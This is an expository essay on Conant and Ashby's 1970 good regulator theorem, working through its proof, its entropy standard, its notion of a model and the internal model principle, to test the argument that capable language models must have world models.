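# The good regulator theorem and the claim that language models must have world models

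## The argument and the terms it uses

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication. Roger Conant, an information engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the field's founders, published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They asked whether controlling a complicated system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires a model of it, or whether a model is just one convenient method. They concluded that a model is necessary, but they proved a narrower claim than their title states. Under stated conditions, the simplest of the best possible regulators chooses its actions by a fixed rule from the states of the system it regulates.

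The paper's title is better known than its proof. Many people take the theorem to establish that any capable system must contain a model of its world (the "popular reading" from here on). Some apply this reading to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and argue as follows.

1. Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
2. A capable language model is a good regulator, or near enough to one.
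3. So a capable language model has a model of the world.

Conant and Ashby drew the same kind of inference about the brain. They wrote that because the brain regulates for its owner's survival, there could no longer be any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must."

Step 1 depends on what Conant and Ashby proved and what they counted as a model, and the next two sections test it on both points. The later section on how people have cited the theorem traces how step 1 came to sound stronger than the proof behind it. Step 2 requires someone to say what a language model regulates and by what actions, which the section on putting a language model into the theorem covers. Step 3 can also be tested through later theorems with different premises and through experiments on what trained networks contain. If this argument fails, language models may still have world models, but the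 evidence for that has to come from somewhere else.

### Cybernetics and regulation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the field, defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication "in the animal and the machine". Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook for biologists with little mathematics, called it the art of steermanship. He wanted one vocabulary for brains, automatic pilots and economies, so he described machines by what they do and ignored what they are made of. One of his examples pairs a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and dipping into liquid, with an electrical circuit. If an engineer tunes the parts to match, both systems produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and no test of behaviour can tell them apart if their parts are hidden. Claims in this tradition about what a regulator "is" are therefore primarily claims about how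 it behaves. The name cybernetics has since gone out of fashion, though Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, regards today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's project.

Ashby uses "regulate" to mean keeping something that matters within limits despite disturbances. For example, a water bath with a thermostat should stay between 36 and 37 °C while people add cold water, leave doors open and dip cold objects into it. To choose between two such baths, Ashby would expose both to similar disturbances for a day and compare their temperature records. The better bath is the one where he can't tell from the record what happened during the day. A good regulator keeps disturbances from showing up in the thing that matters.

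Ashby also saw that the thermostat's control can never be perfect. It gets no information about a cold flask until the water has begun to cool, and the better it holds the temperature, the less information it gets. A mouse that runs for its hole when the cat approaches does better, because it responds to the threat before the cat reaches it.

The example in the 1970 paper is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture all vary. Conant and Ashby call the set of variables in the hunter's brain the regulator, R, and everything else in the dynamics of bird and gun the regulated system, S. R and S together determine the outcome, Z, because an aim that hits a bird crossing from the left will miss one climbing to the right. The hunter is a good regulator if, whatever the disturbances, R is matched to S so that the shot hits.

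### Entropy

Hitting the bird is one standard of success. For their proof Conant and Ashby chose another, that the outcome should be as predictable as possible, and they measured unpredictability by entropy. If the outcome z occurs with probability p(z), the entropy of Z in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each. Since log₂ ½ is −1, each contributes half a bit, and the entropy is 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has one outcome with probability 1, and since log₂ 1 is 0, its entropy is 0 bits. A bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time comes in between, at about 0.88 bits.

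Entropy suits outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as Conant and Ashby's example of the species of fish that a trawler brings up. Its drawback is that it does not depend on which outcome is the likely one. A hunter who always misses has an outcome entropy of 0 bits, the same as a hunter who never misses.

### Mapping, homomorphism and isomorphism

A game in Ashby's textbook connects entropy with mappings. One player, representing the disturbance, picks 1, 2 or 3. The other player, the regulator, knows the number and replies with α, β or γ. A table gives the outcome for each pair of choices, and the regulator wants the outcome to be *a*.

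| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator gets an *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, so the entropy of the outcome is 0 bits. That list of answers is a mapping, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. A mapping may give several inputs the same output, so "always play α" is also a mapping, though a poor one here. If the three numbers come up equally often, it yields *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and the entropy rises to about 1.58 bits.

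A homomorphism is a mapping that also preserves some structure. One example maps every whole number to the label "even" or "odd". Multiplying two numbers and then labelling the result gives the same answer as labelling the numbers first and then multiplying the labels. For instance, six times seven is 42, which is even, and an even number times an odd number is even. The labels leave out nearly everything about the numbers (42 can't be recovered from "even"), but they still have a complete multiplication table of their own.

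An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that preserves structure. Ashby's example is a photographic negative and its print. The print reverses light and dark, but circles stay circles and parallel lines stay parallel. Each point in the negative corresponds to exactly one point in the print, and vice versa.

The everyday word "model" suggests at least a homomorphism, since a model railway or a map of the underground preserves some of the relations among the parts of the original. A mapping alone need not preserve any. In the number game, the list of winning replies doesn't show how disturbance 1 is related to disturbance 2, or which is likely to follow the other. Conant and Ashby used all three terms in the 1970 paper, and how strong step 1 is depends on which of them the proof supports.

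### Language models

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "she put the kettle on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

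The probabilities come from pretraining. A training program runs the network over human writing and, at each position, penalises it more the lower the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty in bits is −log₂ of that probability, so it is 1 bit if the network gave the right token a probability of ½ and 2 bits if it gave ¼. The program then changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

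The initial training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. An agent is such a model with access to tools. It writes a command to search the web, edit a file or click a button. A surrounding program carries out the command and returns the result as new text. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

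These differences matter for step 2. The network's outputs don't change the text used in pretraining. An agent looks much more like the hunter than a network in pretraining does, because its commands alter files and web pages and it then has to deal with the results.

The best of these systems are competent, and the dispute is over what follows from that. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating computer software. The figure is Anthropic's own, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) advises readers to treat such numbers as claims, but even a much lower score would indicate a capable system. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, sets out three possible explanations: approximate retrieval from memorised text, a large stock of brittle shortcuts, or something like the robust world models that people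 seem to use. She recalls an image classifier that was good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones on photographs like those in its training set. It had learned, among other things, to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, which a high score alone would not have revealed.

### Four senses of "has a model"

The conclusion in step 3 is also ambiguous, because people mean different things by "having a model". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition, and Mitchell quotes several rival ones. This section separates four claims, using the water bath as the example for each.

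1. Dependence: the system's outputs depend on the state of the world. An ordinary thermostat qualifies, since the heater comes on when the water is cold and goes off when it is warm.
2. Information: something inside the system carries information about that state. Fit the bath with a recorder that stores the temperature every second, and an observer could read the state off the record, even if the heater makes no use of it.
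3. Prediction: the system can work out how the state will change. A controller might compute how warm the water will be five minutes after a cold flask goes in.
4. Use: the system acts on its predictions. The heater comes on as somebody approaches with the flask, before the water has cooled at all. Ashby picked out this very feat as one that a thermostat cannot manage.

A system that acts on sound predictions also meets the other three descriptions, but the reverse need not hold. Dependence provides a little information, because anyone who sees the heater come on can infer that the water was cold. That is at most one bit, much less than a stored picture of the bath would contain.

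Mitchell describes a scale of models due to Jacob Andreas of MIT. The scale starts with a look-up table of memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. Next, a map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will stand relative to one another at another time. A simulator that includes gravity can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The look-up table requires only dependence, the map holds information, and the orrery and the simulator both yield predictions, the simulator even for conditions that have never occurred. None of them amounts to use, because somebody has to consult it. Inside a brain or a network, some mechanism would have to do the consulting, and Mitchell says that what this mechanism is remains ill-understood.

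Definitions in AI research mostly require more than dependence. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives a definition that does not require prediction. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation splits into two stages, where the first computes the robot's state on a simplified floor plan from the image and the second computes the motor commands from that state. Further conditions exclude cases in which the floor plan is a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Using information about the present state of the room in this way already goes well beyond what a thermostat does.

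People who hear that language models "have world models" usually take "model" in a sense near the strong end of this range, one that includes prediction and probably use. The argument holds only if "model" means the same thing in step 3 as in step 1. If the theorem proves only dependence, step 3 in its strong sense does not follow, even for a language model that regulates perfectly.

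## What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem and its proof take up little more than a page of the 1970 paper, and they concern a situation much simpler than an airport or a brain. There is a list of states the regulated system can be in, a list of actions the regulator can take and a list of possible outcomes. Each state s occurs with a fixed probability p(s), and the regulator responds with an action r. The state and the action together determine the outcome z by a rule ψ, so that z = ψ(r, s). Time plays no part, since each round consists of one state, one action and one outcome.

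In the proof, a regulator is a table giving the probability p(r|s) of each action r in each state s. In state s1, for example, a regulator might take action a with probability 0.7 and action b with probability 0.3. If a regulator always takes the same action in a given state, its table contains only ones and zeros. The table does not describe the regulator's inner workings. Together with p(s) and ψ, the table determines the probability of each outcome, and therefore the entropy H(Z).

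Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other table gives a lower H(Z). Their theorem, as printed, is that the "simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" (the reguland is the regulated system) "produces events R which are related to the events S by a mapping", h: S → R. This means that the system's state determines the regulator's action.

### The proof

The proof begins with a lemma: all the actions that an optimal regulator ever uses in a given state lead to the same outcome.

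Suppose this were false. Then in some state the regulator sometimes takes action r1, which leads to outcome z1, and sometimes takes r2, which leads to a different outcome z2. If the regulator used one of these actions slightly more often in that state and the other slightly less, some probability would move from one outcome to the other. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. For example, if two outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and at 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.88 bits. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a move in either direction lowers it. A regulator altered in the right direction would therefore have a lower H(Z), so the original was not optimal. The argument needs the state to have a probability above zero, because what a regulator does in a state that never occurs does not affect H(Z).

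The lemma still allows an optimal regulator to choose at random among several actions in a given state, as long as they all have the same outcome. The last step of the proof removes this randomness by picking any one of those actions and using it every time, which leaves H(Z) unchanged. Doing this in every state produces a table of ones and zeros, which is a mapping from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense".

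A fair restatement of the theorem is that for every optimal regulator there is an equally successful one that follows a mapping from the system's states to its own. The proof of this is sound, but the result is much weaker than the title's claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about the paper in *The Internal Model Principle*, a January 2016 post on his blog Azimuth, and reported that he had got stuck. He complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and "don't clearly state the hypotheses and conclusion of their theorem", and he gave his own guess at its core instead. Other close readings are hard to find. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, a paper on a related result from control theory, cites Baez as an example of the limited discussion of the theorem and reports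 no detailed treatments.

One obstacle for Baez was a formula that comes well before the theorem, ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ. Here G is the set of good outcomes, φ is the rule by which a disturbance produces a state of the system, and ρ is the rule by which the same disturbance produces an action of the regulator. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez on another blog, interprets the formula through the games in Ashby's textbook. On this reading, the regulator must answer each of the disturber's moves with one that gives a goal value in the table. In the number game described earlier, with *a* as the goal, the regulator must answer 1, 2 and 3 with β, α and γ respectively.

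Read this way, the formula is a sensible definition of regulation, but the proof doesn't use it. The proof defines success by entropy rather than by a goal, as the formula does. The formula also assumes that the regulator responds to each disturbance with one fixed action, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to prove about states.

### An assumption that does no work

Two regulators could reach the same minimal entropy with different outcome probabilities, p(Z). Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same p(Z). They write that dropping this assumption would complicate the proof "without affecting it in any essential way".

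Conant and Ashby were right that the assumption is not essential, and they could have left it out without complicating anything. The lemma compares an optimal regulator with a slightly altered copy of itself, so it doesn't matter what other optimal regulators exist or which outcomes they produce.

The strict concavity of entropy gives the same result more directly. A mixture of two different sets of outcome probabilities has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. Take a regulator that tosses a coin between r1 and r2 in some state. Its p(Z) is a mixture of the p(Z) from always using r1 in that state and the p(Z) from always using r2. If those two differ, the mixture has a higher entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator could lower the entropy by always using the response that produces the lower one. If they are the same, tossing the coin doesn't change the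 entropy.

Alfred Harwood sets out this argument in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* and concludes that the uniqueness assumption is unnecessary. He considers four cases: always using r1 gives the lower entropy, always using r2 does, the two give equal entropies from different probabilities, or they give identical probabilities. A regulator can randomise and still be optimal only in the last case.

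### Three states and four regulators

A small example shows what the theorem covers. The system has three states, the regulator has three actions, and there are two outcomes, good and bad.

| State | Probability | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1/2 | good | good | bad |
| s2 | 1/4 | good | bad | bad |
| s3 | 1/4 | good | bad | bad |

Action a works in every state, b works only in s1, and c never works. Here are four regulators for this system, each with an outcome entropy of 0 bits.

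| Regulator | In s1 | In s2 and s3 | Outcome | Randomness left in the action | Information shared with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant a | a | a | always good | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Switcher | b | a | always good | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin-tosser | a or b, ½ each | a | always good | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Constant c | c | c | always bad | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The randomness left in the action, H(R|S), is the action's entropy once the state is known, averaged over the states. The Coin-tosser's action has 1 bit of entropy in s1, which comes up half the time, and 0 bits in the other states, so its H(R|S) is 0.5 bits. A regulator follows a mapping from states to actions exactly when H(R|S) is zero.

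The information shared with S is the action's entropy minus that leftover randomness. The Switcher plays a and b equally often, so its action has 1 bit of entropy. The state determines the action, so the whole bit is shared with S. Anyone who sees the action learns whether the state is s1, which is 1 of the 1.5 bits needed to identify the state. The Coin-tosser plays b a quarter of the time, so its action has 0.81 bits of entropy. Subtracting the 0.5 bits of leftover randomness leaves 0.31 bits shared with S.

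A regulator that tosses a coin between a and c in s1 and otherwise plays a illustrates the lemma. The outcome is bad a quarter of the time, and H(Z) is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always played a in s1, H(Z) would be 0 bits, and if it always played c there, H(Z) would be 1 bit. The coin toss does worse than the average of these two fixed policies, which is 0.5 bits, as concavity requires.

Of the 27 mappings from three states to three actions, six have zero outcome entropy. Two of these, Constant a and the Switcher, always produce the good outcome, and the other four always produce the bad one. These two outcome distributions differ but have the same entropy, so the system violates the uniqueness assumption, though the theorem still holds for it.

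### "Every" and "simplest"

The Coin-tosser is an optimal regulator that doesn't follow a mapping, so it is a counterexample to the "every" in the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators in the first of four comments after the proof, where they write that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" and that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms", in showing what its title claims.

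A defender can reply that the exceptions are harmless, because discarding noise doesn't make a regulator less successful. If the Coin-tosser's toss is replaced with a fixed choice, it becomes Constant a or the Switcher and still produces the good outcome every time. This helps designers, as Conant and Ashby point out in their second comment, because they can look for the best regulator only among the mappings. In the example, that means checking 27 candidates instead of an infinite number of probability tables.

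But the reply is much less helpful for working out what an existing regulator is like. If noise does not impair regulation, selecting regulators for success gives no reason to expect the noise to disappear. A regulator produced by evolution or training may be optimal and still be full of harmless randomness. To conclude that it follows a mapping, we would need to know something besides its success, for example that randomness uses energy and that the process that produced the regulator penalised energy use.

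In the theorem, "simplest" means only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness, which is also how Harwood explains the term. It doesn't mean that the regulator has few parts or a short description. If a system has a million states and a and b both work in all of them, a device that tosses a coin each time counts as unnecessarily complex, while a device that stores an arbitrary list of a million a's and b's, one for each state, counts as simplest. If the standard were ease of construction, the simplest regulator would be Constant a, which doesn't need a sensor because it does the same thing in every state.

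### "Good"

Constant c always produces the bad outcome. It is still optimal, and it is as simple as a regulator can be in the theorem's sense, so the theorem applies to it.

This follows from choosing entropy as the standard. Conant and Ashby mention three standards of success: the outcome falls within a set of good outcomes, its root-mean-square (a measure of typical size, usually of an error) is small on some numerical scale, or its entropy is small. They adopt entropy, which also suits outcomes that can only be classified, such as the chain of amino acids that a ribosome builds in a cell. They acknowledge that a mathematician could devise cases in which the measures give conflicting results, but say that the measures tend to be similar, since complete constancy makes both entropy and root-mean-square zero.

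An outcome can have low entropy and still be far from its target. A water bath that should be near 36.5 °C but stays at exactly 50 °C has an outcome entropy of zero, although its root-mean-square error is 13.5 degrees. A bath whose readings are spread evenly over the ten values from 36.50 to 36.59 °C has an entropy of 3.3 bits, although any laboratory would prefer it. By the entropy measure, a ribosome that always built the same wrong protein would also be a perfect regulator.

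*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which compares the theorem with two others, lists as a limitation that the entropy standard "can reward trivial predictable outcomes". A commenter on Harwood's post objected that no one would call a narrow spread of outcomes regulation if it could be centered anywhere. Harwood replied that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. In Harwood's example, a thermostat could average 25 °C by making every temperature from −25 to 75 °C equally likely, and a better one would narrow the range. The commenter answered that a worse thermostat could produce an equally narrow range around 40 °C. Harwood conceded that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name.

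Entropy is easier to defend than this exchange suggests. Confining the outcomes may be the hard part of regulation, and choosing where to confine them may be a separate, easier problem. Adjusting the sights will fix a rifle that puts every shot in the same hole a foot to the left of the target, but a rifle that scatters its shots over the whole field needs repair. In the example, anyone who can build Constant c can build Constant a just as easily.

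This defence works when the good outcome is as easy to secure as the bad one. If one entry in the example changes so that action a fails in s3, no action works in s3, and a regulator can get the good outcome at most three times out of four, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Always choosing c still gives the bad outcome every time, with an entropy of 0 bits. The entropy standard therefore ranks a regulator that always fails above one that usually succeeds, which leaves no separate choice of target. Another forum critic makes the point with a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only on some days, so the most predictable policy is to leave the rubbish there.

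Adding random noise to bad outcomes can make the standard favour good ones. Suppose that every bad outcome comes with a record of ten coin tosses, giving it 1,024 equally likely versions. In the altered example, always playing c then has an entropy of 10 bits, while always playing a has 0.81 bits plus a quarter of ten, or about 3.3 bits, so a is better by this standard. However, the outcome now depends on the coins as well as on the state and the action, which the 1970 proof excludes but Harwood's generalisation allows. Virgo and colleagues avoid the problem by defining regulation in terms of a goal. They specify a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within that set for ever.

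The choice of entropy is a bigger problem for the paper's title than for its mathematics. Suppose instead that a regulator is optimal if it makes the good outcome as probable as possible. In each state, it should use an action that gives the good outcome, if there is one. If several do, it can always use the same one, and if none does, the choice makes no difference. The result is again a mapping from states to actions. The proof is even easier than the original because each state can be treated separately. This isn't possible with entropy, because the effect of an action in one state depends on the actions in the others. For example, playing c in s1 adds no entropy if the regulator plays c everywhere else, but it adds a whole bit if the regulator plays a everywhere else. The goal-based standard correctly rules out Constant c. It does not rule out Constant a, a mapping that ignores its input,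 and this matters more for whether a mapping deserves the name "model".

### What the regulator can see

Conant and Ashby search for the best table p(r|s) among all possible tables. This assumes that the regulator can respond differently to any two states, and so has exact information about which state has occurred. Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. The original theorem does not cover a regulator that can see only the first five.

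In the number game, a player who knows which of three equally likely numbers has come up can get the outcome *a* every time, so the entropy is 0. If the player can see only whether the number is 1, then 2 and 3 look the same, and every reply gives different outcomes for them. The lowest entropy the player can reach is then 0.92 bits. Reaching it may be excellent play with such a limited view, but it is not optimal in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not cover it.

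The theorem's conclusion can fail when the regulator sees the system imperfectly. A hunter in mist may get different glimpses of two birds on the same flight path, and the best aim depends on the glimpse. The aim is then a function of what the hunter sees, not of where the bird is, even if the hunter's responses contain no randomness. Harwood's generalisation, which covers this case, shows that the best noise-free regulator's action is a function of its observation, and that two observations lead to the same action if they leave the same probabilities over the system's states. John Wentworth's repair of the theorem takes this idea further.

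Conant and Ashby themselves discuss one kind of limited access. In what they call cause-controlled regulation, the regulator gets information directly from the source of the disturbance. In error-controlled regulation, it gets information only through the disturbance's effects on the system. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat when the temperature of the blood falls. This is error control, because the blood has to cool first. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling. The skin senses the cold air and the nervous system responds before any error occurs, so the error-controlled reflex acts only as a reserve.

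Conant had analysed the distinction in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), where he showed that error control always leaves some variation in the outcome. In the 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby therefore call it "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and from then on consider cause control, adding that much of what they say also holds for error control. In their third comment after the proof, they say that the theorem applies equally well to both arrangements, because the proof does not mention how the regulator gets its information.

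This overstates what the theorem covers. Error control is inferior because the correction comes late, but the theorem's set-up leaves out time and so cannot represent the delay. The proof matches each action with the state that prompted it, whereas a cow that starts to generate heat after its blood has cooled is acting on a state that has already changed. If error control can only reduce the entropy to some level above zero, while a free choice of p(r|s) would reduce it to zero, then the error-controlled regulator is not optimal and the theorem does not apply to it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* also notes that the theorem makes no explicit claim about stability, meaning whether a system settles down again after a push, which is also a question about time.

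The commenter on Harwood's post pressed this point hardest. A thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, but not the draughts and weather that disturb it. He concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats or to any of control theory, and asked for one practical example where it does apply. Harwood replied that the theorem uses a toy model and that he couldn't give an example that would meet all the objections. He suggested picturing a process that restarts at every time step, beginning with the state and ending with the outcome. For systems that run continuously, he pointed to the internal model principle instead.

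The commenter overstates his case, since some heating systems use an outdoor sensor to adjust the boiler before the house cools, which is cause control. But ordinary feedback is so common in animals and machines that a theorem about "every good regulator" should cover it.

### From the qualifications to "must"

Conant and Ashby acknowledge these limits. They warn in the introduction that "some qualifications are essential" to the conclusion in the title, and they give several in the comments after the proof. In the last comment, they say that if p(s) changes slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(s) is nearly constant, and that "a time-varying model will be needed" for a system that varies over time.

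A regulator sometimes has to change when the probabilities of the states change. Suppose that it can choose between outcomes x and y in one state, while a second state always leads to x and a third always leads to y. To keep the entropy of the outcomes low, it should choose x in the first state when the second state is more common than the third, and y when the third is more common. But in the earlier three-state example, Constant a is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

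In the discussion that follows, Conant and Ashby begin to drop the qualifications. They write that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that in a very wide class of cases success in regulation implies "that a sufficiently similar model must have been built". But the proof requires simplicity as well as success, and the Coin-tosser is as successful as any regulator could be. The phrase "must have been built" is also a claim about how the model came to exist, as is the abstract's claim that the brain must form models "in learning". The proof only compares finished regulators and doesn't address how they came to have their tables of probabilities.

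The final paragraph still requires a regulator to conform to "the qualifications given", but in the next sentence Conant and Ashby conclude, without qualification, that the brain models its environment because "it must". To derive this from the theorem, they would have to name an outcome whose entropy the brain minimizes and show that the brain has exact access to the relevant states and adds no harmless noise to its responses, but they do none of this.

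The theorem also doesn't apply to a regulator that is only close to optimal, because both the lemma and the removal of noise start from one that is exactly optimal. Suppose that a regulator in the three-state example plays a 99% of the time and c the other 1%, at random, whatever the state. It gets the good outcome 99% of the time, and H(Z) is only 0.08 bits, so it is a good regulator by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't follow a mapping from states to actions.

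The best support for the claim about the brain comes from the abstract, where Conant and Ashby limit it to a brain that is "successful and efficient". If noise wastes energy or slows an animal down, natural selection might remove it, and a well-adapted brain might then come close to following a mapping. This conjecture is reasonable, but the evidence for it would have to come from biology.

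## What the theorem counts as a model

The proof produces a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and the paper's title calls this mapping a model. Conant and Ashby surveyed other definitions of "model" before choosing their own. They reported that attempts to define regulation lead to a few closely related forms, while the attempt to define a model leads to "no such focus".

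Conant and Ashby's survey of models starts with a clear case, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral in which every length is about a hundredth of the original, and moves away from it in small steps. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights of the mountains, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. Electrons flowing through conducting sheets can stand in for water flowing under Arizona. A model sailing boat doesn't behave in proportion to a full-sized one, so relating the two takes a more complicated rule. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else.

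Isomorphism seemed to offer something firmer, but its meaning also changes from one branch of mathematics to another. For systems that change over time, Conant and Ashby quote a definition from the theory of machines. Machine M′ is a homomorphism of machine M if it makes no difference whether one lets M take a step and then translates its new state, or translates the old state first and then lets M′ take a step. In symbols,

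h₁[δ(s, i)] = δ′[h₁(s), h₂(i)],

where δ and δ′ are the machines' rules for the next state, h₁ translates states and h₂ translates inputs. The outputs have to correspond in the same way. They list looser conditions too, including one that ignores internal states and compares only inputs and outputs. With so many definitions available, they admit, it might seem that "one could make practically any assertion one likes", their own title included, and ensure its truth by adjusting the definitions.

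Conant and Ashby still singled out one case, in which the best regulator is a model in the sense that its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". They call this a type of isomorphism, and the paper's abstract uses the word "isomorphic" without this explanation. But the proof doesn't show that h is one-to-one. It also can't show that h preserves the order in which states follow one another, because it leaves out time and so has no next-state map δ.

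A pedestrian at a traffic light can meet the theorem's standard for a model without meeting the definition from machine theory. The light for cars goes from green to amber to red and back to green, and the pedestrian waits on green and amber and walks on red. This maps each of the light's states to an action, and it works every time, so it meets the theorem's standard. The definition from machine theory would require the actions to form a small machine that runs in step with the light, with each action determining the next. They do not, because "wait" is sometimes followed by "wait" and sometimes by "walk". The pedestrian may well know the order of the lights, but the mapping gives no reason to think so.

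### The golf putter

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (*Synthese*, 2024), Imran Thobani argues that this notion of a model is too weak to be worth proving anything about. He makes a triviality argument, which attacks a definition by showing that it lets in far too much. If someone defined a bird as an animal that flies, wasps would be birds. One could then look for a better definition, give up the concept of a bird, or accept that wasps are birds. Thobani recommends a better definition of "model".

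His example for the good regulator theorem is a golfer putting a ball. The system's state S is the location of the hole, the regulator's action R is the angle of the putter, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, and the outcome Z is either "in the hole" or "not in the hole". The ground always slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle. A putter that stays at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location, since a constant is a function of any variable. But the angle does not model where the hole is, or anything else.

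Like the putter, constant a in the three-state example takes the same action whatever the state. Neither regulator therefore has a model even in the sense of dependence, the weakest of the four senses set out earlier. The theorem rules out noise in the action but does not require the action to share any information with the state, and the putter's action shares 0 bits.

A defender can answer that nobody needs to regulate a ball that goes in anyway, and can add the premise that different states require different actions. In the number game, no reply produces *a* against two different numbers, so a player who always gets *a* must answer each number differently, and anyone who hears the reply can work out the number. With the added premise, then, the regulator's action must depend on the state and carry some information about it. However, this follows from the table of outcomes, and the 1970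 proof does not assume that the table requires different replies to different numbers. A list of three replies would also be enough to win the game, so the added premise does not show that a regulator must predict anything.

### The internal model principle

People who want a more rigorous result often cite the internal model principle, a family of theorems from control theory. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) deals with linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) argues in a more general setting that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of the "outside world" to which it responds. *Business World Model* (2026) cites the linear result and the title of Conant and Ashby's paper as the roots of the world models that AI agents use for planning.

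The principle has a sound basis in engineering. Suppose a water bath loses heat at a steady 10 watts and its heater supplies 5 watts for every degree the water is below target. The temperature settles 2 degrees low, because only an error of 2 degrees produces the 10 watts. A heater that supplies 50 watts per degree cuts the error to 0.2 degrees, but no such setting removes it. The error can be removed by adding an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of past errors and adds heat in proportion to the total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and from then on it keeps the heater at 10 watts. The heat loss is constant, and the controller now contains a total that stays constant by itself. If the loss rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller would need a component that oscillates once a day by itself.

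*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states a version that uses only sets and functions, with time moving in steps. The system has three parts: an exosystem that produces the disturbances or the signals to follow, a plant to be controlled, and a controller. Wonham makes four assumptions.

1. Internal stability: wherever the whole system starts, it settles into a pattern in which the exosystem's state fixes the states of the controller and the plant. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra and the other two to an attentive but passive audience.
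2. Exosystem detectability: someone who watched only the controller's states, one after another, could work out which state the exosystem started in, even while regulation is perfect.
3. Perfect regulation: once settled, the whole system stays within a target set of good states.
4. Error feedback: outside events drive the controller only when the system leaves the target set. Within it, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

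From these he derives a mapping γ from the exosystem's states to the controller's with two properties. It is injective, which means that no two exosystem states share a controller state. And the controller, running by its own rule, keeps in step with the exosystem:

α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e)),

where α_E takes the exosystem from one state to the next and α_C does the same for the controller. The 1970 theorem has nothing like this equation. The pedestrian fails the test, because green and amber share the action "wait".

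To prove injectivity, suppose that two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. By error feedback, the controller would then pass through the same sequence of states forever in both cases. An observer of the controller could not tell the two cases apart, which contradicts detectability.

The assumptions therefore already contain much of the conclusion. Internal stability gives the mapping, error feedback gives the controller's independence, and detectability nearly gives the injectivity. Wonham notes that one could drop detectability by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges any states that the controller never distinguishes. The golf putter would then count as a faithful model of a world with one state.

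Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, also find two of the assumptions hard to accept. The first, part of internal stability, is that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They call this difficult to motivate and prove a version without it, in which the controller models the environment, the plant and itself together. The second is that the controller runs independently while the system is meeting its goal. A controller that works against noise and has some margin for error must keep reacting while the system is still within that margin. For example, if a water bath should stay between 36 and 37 °C and its heater comes on at 36.2 °C, the assumption fails whenever an open door cools the water enough to trigger the heater.

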